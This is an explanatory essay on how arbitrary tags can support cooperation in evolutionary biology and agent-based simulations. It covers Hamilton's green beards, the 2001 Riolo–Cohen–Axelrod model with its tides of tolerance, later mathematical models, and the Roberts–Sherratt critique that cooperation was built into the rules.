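# Tag-based cooperation and its invasion by mimics

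## What is a tag, and how could it support cooperation?

In evolutionary biology and in computer simulations of societies, a tag is an arbitrary, observable marker that others can use to decide whether to help its bearer. A tag can be a patch of colour, a smell, a dress code or a number attached to a simulated agent. It does not make its bearer generous, and it matters only because some agents act on it. Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod made the idea widely known in 2001 with a simulation in which agents helped others whose tags resembled their own. In their abstract, which the blog post *Tag-Based Cooperation* (2012) reprints, they stress that this kind of help requires "no memory of past encounters".

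That is a surprising thing to achieve, because help that costs the helper something tends to disappear when agents meet as strangers.

### The donation game

The standard model of the problem is the donation game, in which two agents meet and one, the potential donor, can give the other a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. The 2001 simulation used b = 1 and c = 0.1, so a donation created ten times as much as it consumed. The usual measure of cooperation in a population is the donation rate, the percentage of encounters in which the potential donor gives.

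Suppose that two agents meet once in each role. If both give, each ends with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If neither gives, each ends with 0. If only one gives, the giver ends with −0.1 and the other with 1. An agent is 0.1 better off refusing whatever its partner does, because it ends with 1 instead of 0.9 if the partner gives, and with 0 instead of −0.1 if the partner refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had given.

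In a large population playing this game, a share p of the agents are unconditional helpers, who give to everyone, and the rest never give. Partners meet at random, nobody remembers anything, and each agent is a potential donor once and a potential recipient once per generation. Any agent meets a giver with probability p, whether or not it gives, so a non-helper expects p × 1 and an unconditional helper expects p × 1 − 0.1. These payoffs are 0.5 and 0.4 when half the population gives, and 0.9 and 0.8 when nine tenths of it gives.

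Non-helpers always have a higher average payoff than unconditional helpers, however many helpers there are. If agents with higher payoffs leave more offspring, or if others imitate them, unconditional helpers become rarer, and the average payoff falls from 0.9 when everyone gives to 0 when nobody does. At no point would a single agent gain by going back to giving. Helpers do slightly worse still in a small population, because an agent cannot donate to itself. In a group of 100 with 50 unconditional helpers, each helper has 49 givers among its 99 possible partners, while each non-helper has 50.

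### Assortment

The calculation rests on the assumption that everybody has the same chance of receiving help. Drop it, and let H be the chance that an unconditional helper receives a donation when it is the potential recipient, and N the same chance for a non-helper. The payoffs become H × b − c and N × b. Helping pays when the first is larger, which rearranges to

H − N > c/b.

With b = 1 and c = 0.1, helpers must receive help more often than non-helpers do, by more than ten percentage points. The difference between the two rates is called assortment.

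| Helper's chance of receiving help (H) | Non-helper's chance (N) | Helper's payoff | Non-helper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Helpers in the bottom row receive help 95 times in 100 and still do worse than non-helpers. Whether helpers do better depends on how much more often they receive help than non-helpers do.

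Family life is an obvious source of assortment. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out how much of it relatives supply, using the coefficient of relationship r, roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene through common ancestry. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, Hamilton (1964) summarised the result. For an altruistic trait to spread, each unit of fitness that the altruist loses must bring the relative more than 1/r units, which is the same as r > c/b. With our values of b and c, full siblings (r = 1/2) easily meet this condition, first cousins (1/8, or 0.125) only just meet it, and second cousins (1/32) do not.

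A simplified case shows the connection with H − N. Suppose that a share r of an agent's encounters are with others who inherited the same behaviour from the same ancestor, and that the rest are random. An unconditional helper then meets a giver with probability r + (1 − r)p and a non-helper does so with probability (1 − r)p, so the difference is r whatever the value of p. If r = 1/8, as for cousins, and a fifth of the population gives, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.175, and the helper's payoff is slightly higher, at 0.2 against 0.175.

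### From the green beard to Holland's tags

Kinship gives only the probability that another animal carries a particular gene. Much of Hamilton's paper concerns cues that animals might use to improve this estimate, such as whether they meet near home or whether the other animal looks familiar. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for two or three days after hatching and drive them away by the end of the first week, which is about when chicks start to wander into neighbouring nests. Noddies, a kind of tern, nest in trees and never learn to recognise their young.

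Hamilton then considered a case in which such cues are useless. Nestlings are all equally related to one another, but only about half of a nestling's full siblings share any given rare gene it carries. A nestling that could identify those siblings would do better by helping only them than by helping all of its siblings. With a benefit of b = 1 and a cost of c = 0.1, measured in copies of the gene, a donation to a random full sibling returns 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 on average, while a donation to a certain carrier returns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

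Hamilton suggested that tag-based cooperation would require "something like a supergene", a genetic unit that produces a perceptible feature, the perception of that feature in others, and the social response to it. He granted that this might sound improbable, but replied that the same objections apply to assortative mating, the tendency of like to mate with like, which has evidently evolved many times. His reply is stronger on how such a gene could originate than on whether it would last, because an animal that prefers mates like itself isn't giving out donations that a look-alike could collect. Hamilton also saw that the same mechanism could lead animals to harm those unlike themselves.

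Richard Dawkins gave the idea its name in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). In the chapter *Genesmanship*, he notes that a gene for albinism would spread if it also made its bearers save other albinos. But he saw no reason to expect albinos to be especially nice to each other, since the gene would need two independent effects, pale complexion and selective kindness. He then imagined a gene that produces both a green beard and a tendency to be nice to people with green beards. He thought such a gene was possible but unlikely, because a green beard is just as likely to come with an unrelated trait, such as ingrowing toenails, as with kindness to others who have one.

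Dawkins also considered a less arbitrary marker, the altruistic act itself. An animal might rescue anyone drowning as a result of trying to save somebody else, since such an individual probably carries the life-saving gene too. He found this rather implausible as well. Unlike a beard, though, this marker requires its bearer to do at least some of the helping.

The modern usage is close to Hamilton's. A green beard is a gene, or a set of tightly linked genes, that produces a marker, recognition of that marker in others, and help towards those who bear it. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain that the thought experiment shows that the spread of a social behaviour depends on relatedness at the gene underlying it, not across the whole genome. Two strangers with green beards may be otherwise unrelated, so a costly donation from one to the other promotes the green-beard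 gene but not the donor's other genes. This creates a genetic conflict within each bearer, and a mutation elsewhere in the genome that silenced the helping could spread. Biologists long considered green beards an entertaining theoretical possibility, but they have since identified examples in yeast, slime moulds and fire ants.

Tags came into agent simulations separately, from computer science. John Holland had already used them in classifier systems, which are programs made up of many simple competing rules. A tag worked as an address, letting one rule send a message to a selected set of others. By the 1990s he was working on what researchers at the Santa Fe Institute call complex adaptive systems, and Holland (1993) described economies, ecosystems and immune systems as large numbers of diverse agents that learn as they interact.

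Holland proposed in that working paper that labels could structure such a population without central direction. A label means nothing at first. If agents prefer to deal with others who share their label, and successful agents pass on label and behaviour together, the label can come to predict how its bearer will act, without prior agreement on its meaning. He applied this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where he expected tags to help spread tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. He gave no detailed model or results.

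*The Effects of Tag-Mediated Selection of Partners in Evolving Populations* (Riolo, 1997) modelled agents that each carried a tag, an arbitrary number between 0 and 1. In each generation, an agent played a small sample of the others, favouring those with similar tags. An evolutionary algorithm then used the accumulated payoffs to produce the next generation. Cooperation could emerge if searching for partners reduced payoffs only slightly and the games ran for enough rounds. Unlike the agents in the 2001 simulation, these agents played each partner repeatedly and could respond to what it had just done, so the tags were assisting reciprocity.

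Early work also gave reason for caution about how much tags can organise. Holland built them into Echo, a simulated ecology in which agents recognise one another's external characteristics and interact selectively. In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau examined a series of Echo runs and concluded that the model lacked the diversity of hierarchically organised groupings that Holland's theory led them to look for.

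### What a tag system needs

Hamilton's supergene and Holland's labels both require a visible marker, a rule that responds to it (such as "give to those who carry my marker"), and a link between marker and helping, so that agents who display the marker also help. In such a system, a helper is an agent that carries a tag and donates to others who share it.

Under these conditions, even a small minority of helpers can prosper, because the tag lets them avoid the cost of helping outsiders and keeps the benefits among its bearers. Suppose that ten of 100 agents are helpers with a common tag, and the other ninety lack the tag and never give. A helper's partner is another helper in 9 cases out of 99, so it gives in 9 per cent of encounters and receives in 9 per cent, for an average payoff of about 0.09 × 0.9, or 0.08. The ninety others get nothing. If the ten gave to everyone, each would lose 0.1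 per encounter and receive 0.09 on average, a small net loss, while the ninety would receive 0.10 each. The condition H − N > c/b applies to this unconditional helping, whereas helpers who respond to a tag bear the cost only when they meet a bearer.

The weak point of tag-based cooperation is the link between the marker and helping. Because the marker is arbitrary, an agent can display it and accept donations without giving any of its own resources.

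A mimic bears the tag and receives help because of it, but does not help other bearers. One of the two ways mimics arise is by descent, when an agent inherits the tag from helpers but has lost the helping behaviour, for example through a mutation. Hamilton described much the same danger in clones, whose members should be perfectly altruistic towards one another because they are genetically identical. He noted that a selfish mutation in a clone has an immediate advantage, and that the damage it later does to its own line slows its spread without stopping it completely.

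A mimic by copying is an outsider that acquired the tag, and it may have no helpers among its ancestors. An example is a stranger who buys a club's tie to get into its free dinner. Mimics by copying and mimics by descent require different defences. Tight genetic linkage between the tag and helping makes mimics by descent rarer, because the two are seldom separated in reproduction, but it does not stop an outsider that can produce the tag by some other means.

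Tags differ from better-known routes to cooperation in what an agent must know about its partner. Under direct reciprocity, an agent helps those who have helped it before, so partners must meet again and remember each other. Under reputation, an agent helps those who have helped others, so information about past conduct must spread. Animals that recognise relatives by shared upbringing favour those they grew up with or raised, which requires a history of contact that a stranger cannot simply adopt, as it could a tag.

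A tag can support cooperation between agents who have never met and will not meet again. Whether this makes it a separate mechanism is disputed. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak, commenting on the 2001 simulation in a passage that *Tag-Based Cooperation* reprints, classed it as kin selection, either classical if agents inherit their traits genetically or "social" if they inherit them culturally, like a dress code. On their reading, agents who share a tag are relatives of a kind, and the tag is useful as long as they also share the habit of giving.

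## How did Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's agents come to cooperate?

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) described the simple simulation that Sigmund and Nowak classed as kin selection. They gave each of 100 agents a tag t between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T of zero or more, the largest tag difference at which the agent would still donate. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.05 helps anyone whose tag lies between 0.35 and 0.45. Each agent met so few others in a generation that a given pair seldom met again.

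### The rules

Tags and tolerances started at random, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each generation then ran as follows.

1. Every agent drew P others at random and had one opportunity to donate to each. The same partner could come up more than once. On average, each agent was also a potential recipient P times.
2. Agent A donated to agent B if |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A, that is, if the difference between their tags was no larger than A's tolerance. A then lost c and B gained b.
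3. Every agent compared its total score with that of one other agent picked at random. The higher scorer left one offspring, which inherited its tag and tolerance.
4. Each offspring had a probability of 0.1 of receiving a new tag, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Also with probability 0.1, its tolerance changed by a random amount from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. If the result was below zero, the tolerance became zero.

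In the third step, the best agent has two offspring on average, because it wins its own comparison and, on average, one that another agent makes with it. The median agent averages one offspring and the worst has none. Riolo and colleagues point out that this step can also represent learning, with agents copying the tag and tolerance of one that has done better. They did 30 runs of 30,000 generations for every combination of P and c, always with b = 1.

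Only the donor's tolerance counts in the second step, so one agent can help another that would not help it back. If A has a tag of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.05, while B has a tag of 0.43 and a tolerance of 0.01, A donates to B whenever it gets the chance and B never donates to A. This asymmetry eventually brings down every successful group in the simulation.

### Donation rates

With three pairings per generation and a cost of 0.1, agents donated in 73.6 per cent of encounters, compared with 4.3 per cent with two pairings. Riolo and colleagues explain that with more pairings an agent is more likely to meet another that will donate to it, so similar agents spread more easily in later generations.

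Even with ten pairings, the donation rate did not go above 79.2 per cent, and mutation accounts for most of the shortfall. If all parents had the same tag, about a tenth of their offspring would still receive a new one, so only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of encounters would be between two agents with the old tag. Traulsen and Schuster (2003), in *A minimal model for tag-based cooperation*, reran the simulation without tag mutations, and the donation rate quickly rose to 100 per cent.

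Raising the cost of donating, c, from 0.05 to 0.3 made no difference to the donation rate, but the rate was 24.7 per cent at c = 0.5 and 2.2 per cent at c = 0.6. The arithmetic of step 3 explains why. With three pairings, an agent loses at most 3c by donating. When c is below one third, this is less than the benefit of receiving one donation, so an agent that receives one donation fewer than another cannot make up the difference by refusing to donate. The ranking of agents is therefore the same at any cost below one third. Since reproduction depends only on which of two agents scored higher, costs of 0.05 and 0.3 must give the same results apart from chance. At c = 0.4, refusing three donations saves 1.2, which is more than the benefit of one donation, and the rate starts to fall.

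Some of the low donation rates depend on how ties in score are settled during reproduction, which the paper's description leaves open. Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the program from the published description and at first settled ties at random. With three or more pairings at the standard cost, their results closely matched the originals, but with two pairings they found a donation rate of 42.6 per cent instead of 4.3. They could reproduce the published figure only by letting the agent making the comparison win every tie.

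| Pairings (P) | Cost (c) | Donation rate, Riolo and colleagues (%) | Donation rate with random tie-breaking, Edmonds and Hales (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 79.2 | 79.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 73.5 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 60.1 | 61.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 24.7 | 45.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Ties probably matter so much because hardly anyone donates in a population without a cluster, so most agents score zero. If ties are settled by chance, one tag can spread by luck until several agents share it and begin to help each other. This can't happen if the agent making the comparison always wins ties, because it then keeps its own tag. The jump between two and three pairings, which Riolo and colleagues took as a sign that a mathematical treatment might be possible, therefore depends heavily on the tie rule.

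The level of cooperation also depends on the copying rule. Riolo and colleagues tried a version in which an agent adopts the better scorer's tag and tolerance with a probability proportional to the gap between their scores. With a single pairing per generation, the donation rate was 49 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent under the standard rule. They do not explain the difference, but the standard rule treats a lead of 0.1 like a lead of 1, so an agent that saves the cost of one donation and otherwise does as well as its rival wins the comparison. With proportional copying, that small saving raises an agent's chance of being copied much less than receiving a donation does.

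### How a cluster forms

At the start, tolerances average 0.5 and the donation rate is about 67 per cent, because two random tags lie within T of each other with probability 2T − T², which averages two thirds when T is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This early donation involves no assortment, and it declines because agents with low tolerances receive help from the tolerant, give less themselves and leave more offspring. In the run that Riolo and colleagues describe in detail, the average tolerance had dropped to 0.020 by generation 70 and the donation rate to 43 per cent.

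By then a few small groups happen to have similar tags and low tolerances. Their members help each other and almost nobody else, so they outscore agents whose tags are unlike anyone else's. The larger a group grows, the more donors each member has, so one group pulls ahead of the others. Soon 75 to 80 per cent of the population has tags within each other's tolerance. Riolo and colleagues call this a dominant tag cluster, and it accounts for the high donation rates.

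Starting conditions had little effect on the outcome. Runs in which every agent began with a tolerance of 0.5 or 0.005 soon behaved the same way.

Most members of a cluster descend from one founder. Riolo and colleagues measured this by the share of members with the cluster's most common tag, which averages 79 per cent when a cluster first becomes dominant and 97 per cent ten generations later. The members that disappear in between donate to agents with the common tag and get nothing back from them. Although the paper's title describes cooperation without reciprocity, Riolo and colleagues credit common descent with a strong influence, which fits Sigmund and Nowak's reading.

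### How a cluster falls

Once nearly all members of a cluster have the same tag, tolerance has almost no effect on an agent's score. An agent with a tolerance of 0.010 and one with a tolerance of 0.030 donate to the same partners, because hardly any agents have tags between 0.010 and 0.030 away from theirs. Selection no longer keeps tolerance low, so average tolerance drifts up from 0.010 when a cluster becomes dominant to 0.027 at the cluster's end.

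Higher tolerance makes the cluster easier to exploit. A random new tag has about a 2 per cent chance of falling within 0.010 of the cluster's tag and a 5.4 per cent chance of falling within 0.027 of it. The population produces about ten new tags per generation, so one lands within range about every five generations at first and every two generations later. Most of these newcomers inherit a tolerance similar to everyone else's and donate back. A mutant can exploit the cluster when the members tolerate it but it does not tolerate them.

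Suppose that 80 of the 100 agents form a cluster, each with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02. One other agent is a mutant with a tag of 0.51 and a tolerance of 0.005, and the remaining nineteen have unrelated tags and neither give nor receive. Let P = 3 and c = 0.1. Each agent draws three times from the 99 others, so on average it draws any particular one 3/99 times.

A member receives help from the 79 other members, which adds an expected 79 × 3/99 = 2.39 to its score. It donates to those 79 and to the mutant, which lowers its score by an expected 80 × 3/99 × 0.1 = 0.24, leaving 2.15. The mutant receives help from all 80 members and gives nothing, so its expected score is 80 × 3/99 = 2.42.

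The mutant's lead of 0.27 is small compared with the effect of luck, since an agent that expects 2.4 donations may easily receive one or four. The mutant wins only about 60 per cent of comparisons with a particular member, so many such mutants must vanish before one establishes itself. The odds improve as its offspring multiply, because they share its tag and help each other.

| Old cluster | New cluster | Expected score, old | Expected score, new | Donation rate in the whole population |
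|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 65% |
| 40 | 41 | 0.94 | 2.30 | 49% |
| 1 | 80 | −0.24 | 2.18 | 65% |

Halfway through the takeover, members of the old cluster donate to both groups but receive from only one. They score less than half as much as the newcomers and soon die out. The donation rate drops during the takeover and recovers afterwards. In the run Riolo and colleagues describe, takeovers occurred at generations 226 and 356, and the rate returned to its earlier level each time. The new cluster inherits its founder's low tolerance, which drifts upwards again, and the cycle repeats for as long as the simulation runs.

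The mutant acts as a mimic towards the old cluster, because its tag attracts donations that it does not return. But it does help its own descendants, because tolerance cannot fall below zero and an agent must therefore donate to anyone with exactly its own tag. Each invasion thus leaves a cooperating population, although critics soon objected to the constraint that ensures this. The average donation rate of 73.6 per cent includes all the collapses and recoveries, so it depends on how quickly clusters replace one another as well as on how generous their members are.

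Riolo and colleagues compare the cycle with one found in many models of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. There, conditional cooperators keep defectors out, unconditional cooperators spread by drift because nobody is exploiting them, and defectors then return to exploit the unconditional cooperators. High tolerance in the tag model corresponds to unconditional cooperation. As a biological example, they suggest a population that gradually loses its ability to tell others apart, because nothing penalises the loss, until a more discriminating individual succeeds.

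### Tides of tolerance

In their commentary, Sigmund and Nowak called these fluctuations "tides of tolerance". They considered the evolution of tolerance one of the most attractive features of the simulation. They stressed that tolerance never settles but rises slowly and falls sharply, and that the fall begins within the dominant cluster's own range of tags. A wave of intolerance then passes through the population, and cooperation declines until a new cluster forms. The pattern reminded them of many episodes in history, although they added that it would be foolish to reduce political life to a virtual population.

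Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod were less certain about what makes tolerance rise. They suggested a combination of mutational pressure and kin selection, and asked for tests of how robust the pattern was. In a later comment, *Sympathy and similarity*, Sigmund attributed the rise and fall of tolerance to two opposing advantages. Wider tolerance gives an agent's group more members who can help each other, and narrower tolerance protects it from exploiters. Protection from exploiters fits the 2001 simulation well, but the advantage of wider tolerance is harder to apply to an established cluster. When 97 per cent of members have the same tag, wider tolerance adds almost no one worth helping, so something else must be pushing tolerance up.

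Riolo and colleagues had noted that mutations tend to raise tolerance because it cannot fall below zero. An agent at zero that draws a change of +0.008 moves up to 0.008, but one that draws −0.008 stays at zero. Typical tolerances are only one to three times the size of a typical mutation, so many agents are close enough to zero for this to matter. Traulsen and Schuster reran the original model 10,000 times and found that 50.0 per cent of tolerance mutations raised the value and 39.8 per cent lowered it. In the remaining tenth, the agent was already at zero and stayed there.

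### A model with two tags

To find out whether this bias causes the tides, Traulsen and Schuster simplified the simulation into a model they could solve. Each agent has a red or blue tag and is either tolerant (T = 1), donating to everyone, or intolerant (T = 0), donating only to agents with its own tag. When two agents meet, each can donate to the other. The table shows the row agent's payoff from meeting the column agent.

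| | Tolerant red | Tolerant blue | Intolerant red | Intolerant blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant red | b − c | b − c | b − c | −c |
| Tolerant blue | b − c | b − c | −c | b − c |
| Intolerant red | b − c | b | b − c | 0 |
| Intolerant blue | b | b − c | 0 | b − c |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of tolerant red and tolerant blue agents, and p₃ and p₄ the shares of intolerant red and intolerant blue agents. The average payoffs are

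Π₁ = (b − c)(p₁ + p₂ + p₃) − c p₄

Π₂ = (b − c)(p₁ + p₂ + p₄) − c p₃

Π₃ = (b − c)(p₁ + p₃) + b p₂

Π₄ = (b − c)(p₂ + p₄) + b p₁

Instead of following individual agents, Traulsen and Schuster calculated how these shares change from one generation to the next. A type becomes more common if its payoff is above the population average ⟨Π⟩ and rarer if it is below:

pᵢ(next) = pᵢ + pᵢ(Πᵢ − ⟨Π⟩).

Subtracting the first payoff from the third gives Π₃ − Π₁ = c(p₂ + p₄). An intolerant red agent's payoff is therefore higher than a tolerant red agent's by the cost of a donation times the share of blue agents. Intolerance spreads among the reds when there are many blue agents. Once the blue agents are gone, as inside a dominant cluster, the difference is zero and selection does not act on tolerance.

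Intolerant blue agents can invade a population of reds only if enough of the reds are tolerant. Let x be the share of reds that are intolerant. Every red agent earns b − c, and a rare intolerant blue agent earns b(1 − x), because the tolerant reds donate to it and it gives them nothing. Intolerant blues spread if b(1 − x) > b − c, or x < c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.1, more than 90 per cent of the reds must be tolerant for the invasion to begin.

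These equations alone produce no tides. From almost any starting point, one tag takes over and the other dies out, usually leaving more intolerant than tolerant agents. The mix then stays constant.

Traulsen and Schuster then added a small conversion rate ε, at which intolerant agents turn into tolerant agents with the same tag:

p₁(next) = p₁ + p₁(Π₁ − ⟨Π⟩) + ε p₃

p₂(next) = p₂ + p₂(Π₂ − ⟨Π⟩) + ε p₄

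p₃(next) = p₃ + p₃(Π₃ − ⟨Π⟩) − ε p₃

p₄(next) = p₄ + p₄(Π₄ − ⟨Π⟩) − ε p₄

The population now cycles. If red is dominant, conversion gradually makes the reds more tolerant until x falls below c/b. Intolerant blue agents, which had become very rare but had not disappeared, then multiply as the reds decline. Conversion makes the blues tolerant in turn, and intolerant reds come back. When the conversion rate ε is small, the frequency of the cycle is proportional to ε, so halving ε makes each cycle last about twice as long.

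Traulsen and Schuster conclude that the oscillations require a net surplus of random changes towards tolerance. They also see this surplus as preserving diversity, because without it one tag would win permanently. The oscillations depend on the cost of helping, c, as well. At ε = 0.01, the tags keep replacing each other until c reaches about 0.66, and the oscillations stop above 0.73. When c is high, the blues invade earlier, while the reds still include many intolerant agents. Selection then favours the intolerant reds, and the red cluster can resist the invasion.

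High costs make cooperation collapse in the original 2001 simulation but not in the two-tag model. With two tags, two strangers have a fair chance of sharing one even if no cluster exists, so the donation rate settles at about a half at the highest costs. In the 2001 simulation, two strangers with random tags and tolerances near zero almost never match, and the donation rate was 2.2 per cent at a cost of 0.6. The two-tag model is therefore a better guide to why clusters replace each other than to when they can form.

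The evidence that the bias drives the tides is less direct for the original simulation than for the simplified model. Traulsen and Schuster reran the original without tolerance mutations, and within 100 generations all the agents had inherited the same low tolerance. But removing these mutations removes both the upward bias and the supply of less tolerant mutants, so the rerun cannot separate their effects.

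Five years later, Traulsen (2008), in *Mechanisms for similarity based cooperation*, showed that a finite population does not need the bias. He replaced the shares with N individual agents and allowed any number K of tags. In a population with only one tag, tolerant and intolerant agents have identical payoffs, so either type can replace the other by chance, and a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N. Chance eventually produces a tolerant population, which intolerant agents with another tag then invade. Random effects average out in an infinite population, so Traulsen and Schuster had to add the drift to their model explicitly. The 2001 simulation had only 100 agents, so it had random drift as well as the bias.

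The change from tolerance to intolerance has selection behind it and the change back does not, so Traulsen could work out which state is more common. When selection is weak, the share of time that the population spends in the tolerant state is approximately

½ − β × (K − 1)/K × [(b − c)/12 + N(b + c)/8],

where β is the strength of selection, meaning how strongly payoffs influence who copies whom. With two or more tags this is always less than a half, and calculations with stronger selection gave the same result. Agents that restrict their help to their own tag are therefore more common over time than agents that help everyone. Donation rates stay high all the same, because for most of the time nearly everyone has the same tag.

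Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod's 2001 simulation has no geography, and its dominant clusters do not split into lasting rival tribes. Sigmund and Nowak expected any territorial arrangement to encourage such splits, and worried that tags would become self-enforcing stereotypes that direct intolerance at harmless strangers instead of exploiters. Traulsen and Claussen (2004), in *Similarity based cooperation and spatial segregation*, placed the two-tag model on a grid where each agent interacts with its eight neighbours. Red and blue agents separated into distinct territories whatever the parameters. When the model included conversion towards tolerance, the four types (red or blue, tolerant or intolerant) followed each other across the grid in spiral waves. Traulsen and Schuster had already argued that the colours separate because tolerant agents on a grid can protect themselves from exploiters only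 behind a border of intolerant agents with the same tag.

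## Was cooperation built into their model?

In the 2001 simulation, every invader that brought down a cluster went on to found another, because tolerance could not fall below zero and an agent with zero tolerance still donated to anyone with exactly its own tag. Roberts and Sherratt (2002) argued in *Does similarity breed cooperation?* that this detail of the rules accounted for the cooperation. When they changed it and reran the simulation, agents hardly donated at all.

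### Why identical agents had to donate

Under the original rule, |t_A − t_B| ≤ T_A, an agent can refuse a partner whose tag differs only slightly from its own, but it cannot refuse a copy of itself.

This constraint matters because identical tags were common. Roberts and Sherratt estimated that it applied to up to 97 per cent of the population. That is somewhat too high, because the 97 per cent that Riolo and colleagues reported is the share of a dominant cluster's members with its most common tag, and a dominant cluster contains 75 to 80 per cent of the agents. Even so, roughly three quarters of the population could not refuse to help each other. The strategy that makes cooperation hard to explain, accepting help from one's fellows and giving them none, was unavailable in most of the encounters in which anybody donated.

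Roberts and Sherratt let tolerance fall as low as minus one millionth and left the other rules alone. An agent at that value donates to nobody, since even a tag difference of zero exceeds its tolerance. They picked such a tiny negative number to make it easy for lineages to return to donating. Mutations typically change tolerance by about 0.01, so practically any upward mutation lifts the agent above zero and makes it a donor again. If they had allowed values down to −1, lineages could have drifted so far below zero that they needed many mutations to return.

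Under the new rules, agents donated in an average of 1.48 per cent of encounters (standard error 0.031 percentage points), compared with 73.6 per cent under the original rules. The average is over 30 runs of 30,000 generations, with 300 encounters per generation.

### Defectors that fake nothing

The mimics that destroy cooperation in this version inherit the cluster's tag from parents who donate, but a single mutation in tolerance stops them from donating. Roberts and Sherratt stress that cooperation collapsed even though they had given agents no way to fake a tag.

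Such mimics arise easily. In the original simulation, an invader needed a new tag within the cluster's range, and such a tag turned up about once in five generations when the cluster was young. A never-donor already has the right tag, so it needs only a change in tolerance. In a cluster of 80 agents with a tolerance of 0.010, a tenth of the offspring receive such a change, and about 16 per cent of those changes push tolerance below zero. That makes 80 × 0.1 × 0.16, or about 1.3 new never-donors per generation.

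A never-donor in that cluster receives, on average, the same 2.39 donations as any other member and avoids the 0.24 that the others lose by donating. Its advantage is about as large as that of the intolerant mutant in the original simulation, but its offspring never donate, so donations within the cluster disappear as they multiply.

Roberts and Sherratt explain the original result as a form of kin selection, because agents with the same tag also shared the rule of donating to one another. They contrast this with a green beard, which depends on a link between helping and a particular trait, whereas the 2001 simulation depends on a link between helping and similarity, whatever the trait is. Once agents can refuse to donate to others with the same tag, a matching tag no longer indicates whether an agent will donate.

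The weakest step in this explanation is their suggestion that agents can have identical tags without a recent common ancestor, and so without the same behaviour. A new tag is a random number drawn from a continuous range, so the same tag almost never arises twice, and agents with identical tags nearly always descend from one founder, though not necessarily a recent one. The never-donors have inherited the founder's tag but lost its tolerance, the trait that controls donating. Hamilton made the same point about selfish mutations in a clone.

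Traulsen and Schuster reached a similar conclusion mathematically. In an appendix to their two-tag model, they replaced the intolerant agents, who help their own colour, with agents who help nobody. Colour then no longer affects the payoffs. An agent who donates to everyone earns b − c against another donor and −c against a never-donor, while a never-donor earns b against a donor and 0 against another never-donor. These are the payoffs of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The appendix is a less severe test than Roberts and Sherratt's simulation because its remaining donors give to both colours, so nobody uses tags. Agents in the simulation could still restrict their donations to their own tag, but this did not preserve cooperation.

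### The reply

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They conceded that agents with identical tags always donate in the 2001 simulation, and they confirmed that Roberts and Sherratt's result can be reproduced. But they rejected the conclusion that similarity does not breed cooperation.

They had built a more general model, with their own version at one extreme and Roberts and Sherratt's at the other. They write that between these extremes, similarity can produce cooperation as long as mutation is not biased too strongly towards never donating. The amount of cooperation depends on how often never-donors arise, the number of pairings, the ratio of cost to benefit and how agents copy each other. They also report that cooperation emerged when they added a separate trait that switches donating off altogether.

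The reply gives no donation rate for the general model or for the version with the switch, and no mutation rates. It refers readers to Riolo for the details. "Cooperation emerges" could therefore mean a donation rate of 10 or 70 per cent.

The charge of bias is also hard to reconcile with Roberts and Sherratt's rule. Half of all tolerance mutations go upwards, so about 5 per cent of a never-donor's offspring become donors again. Only 1.6 per cent of the offspring of an agent with a tolerance of 0.010 become never-donors, and the figure cannot exceed 5 per cent even for an agent whose tolerance is zero. Mutation alone would tend to restore donating, but selection works against it. The complaint makes more sense as one about frequency, since never-donors may have arisen too often in that version for any group to last.

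The reply's best argument is that the critics confused the stability of cooperation within one tag group with the rate of cooperation in a population with many tags. According to Riolo and colleagues, nobody disputes that a particular group can be invaded. But while one group dies out, another with more reliable cooperators can grow, so the population may keep donating at a high rate even though none of its groups lasts.

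That argument is logically sound, and a population could work this way. But it does not account for the 1.48 per cent, because Roberts and Sherratt kept the mutations that supply new tags. About ten agents per generation received one, so new groups had many chances to start, but they evidently had little success. A new group of 30 donors with a tolerance of 0.008 would produce about two never-donors every three generations, each carrying the group's new tag. The argument holds only if groups form faster than this process ruins them, and the reply gives no numbers for comparing the two rates.

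Riolo and colleagues also deny that cooperation was built in. They point to their own results for few pairings or high costs, where donation rates were very low, and suggest that rules guaranteeing cooperation would have produced it there as well. I think this is half right. The rules required an agent to donate when it met its own tag, under every setting, but they did not fix in advance whether many agents would come to have the same tag. The 2001 simulation showed that a population starting with random tags ends up with most agents sharing one, which is a real result about how clusters form. It showed little about whether members of a cluster would go on helping each other if they were free to stop.

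Their last point is that some tags are easier to copy than others. An easily copied tag may lead to frequent invasion, while a language or an accent may be hard to pick up. This matters for mimics that copy a tag, but the never-donors in the disputed simulation did not copy theirs. Even a tag that no outsider could imitate would pass from a helper to its non-helping child.

### Ties, clones and copying errors

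A year later, Edmonds and Hales reported that their rebuilt version of the 2001 simulation had given a much higher donation rate at two pairings than the published one, and that a second, independently written program matched the first. This suggested that the discrepancy came from the published description and not from a programming error.

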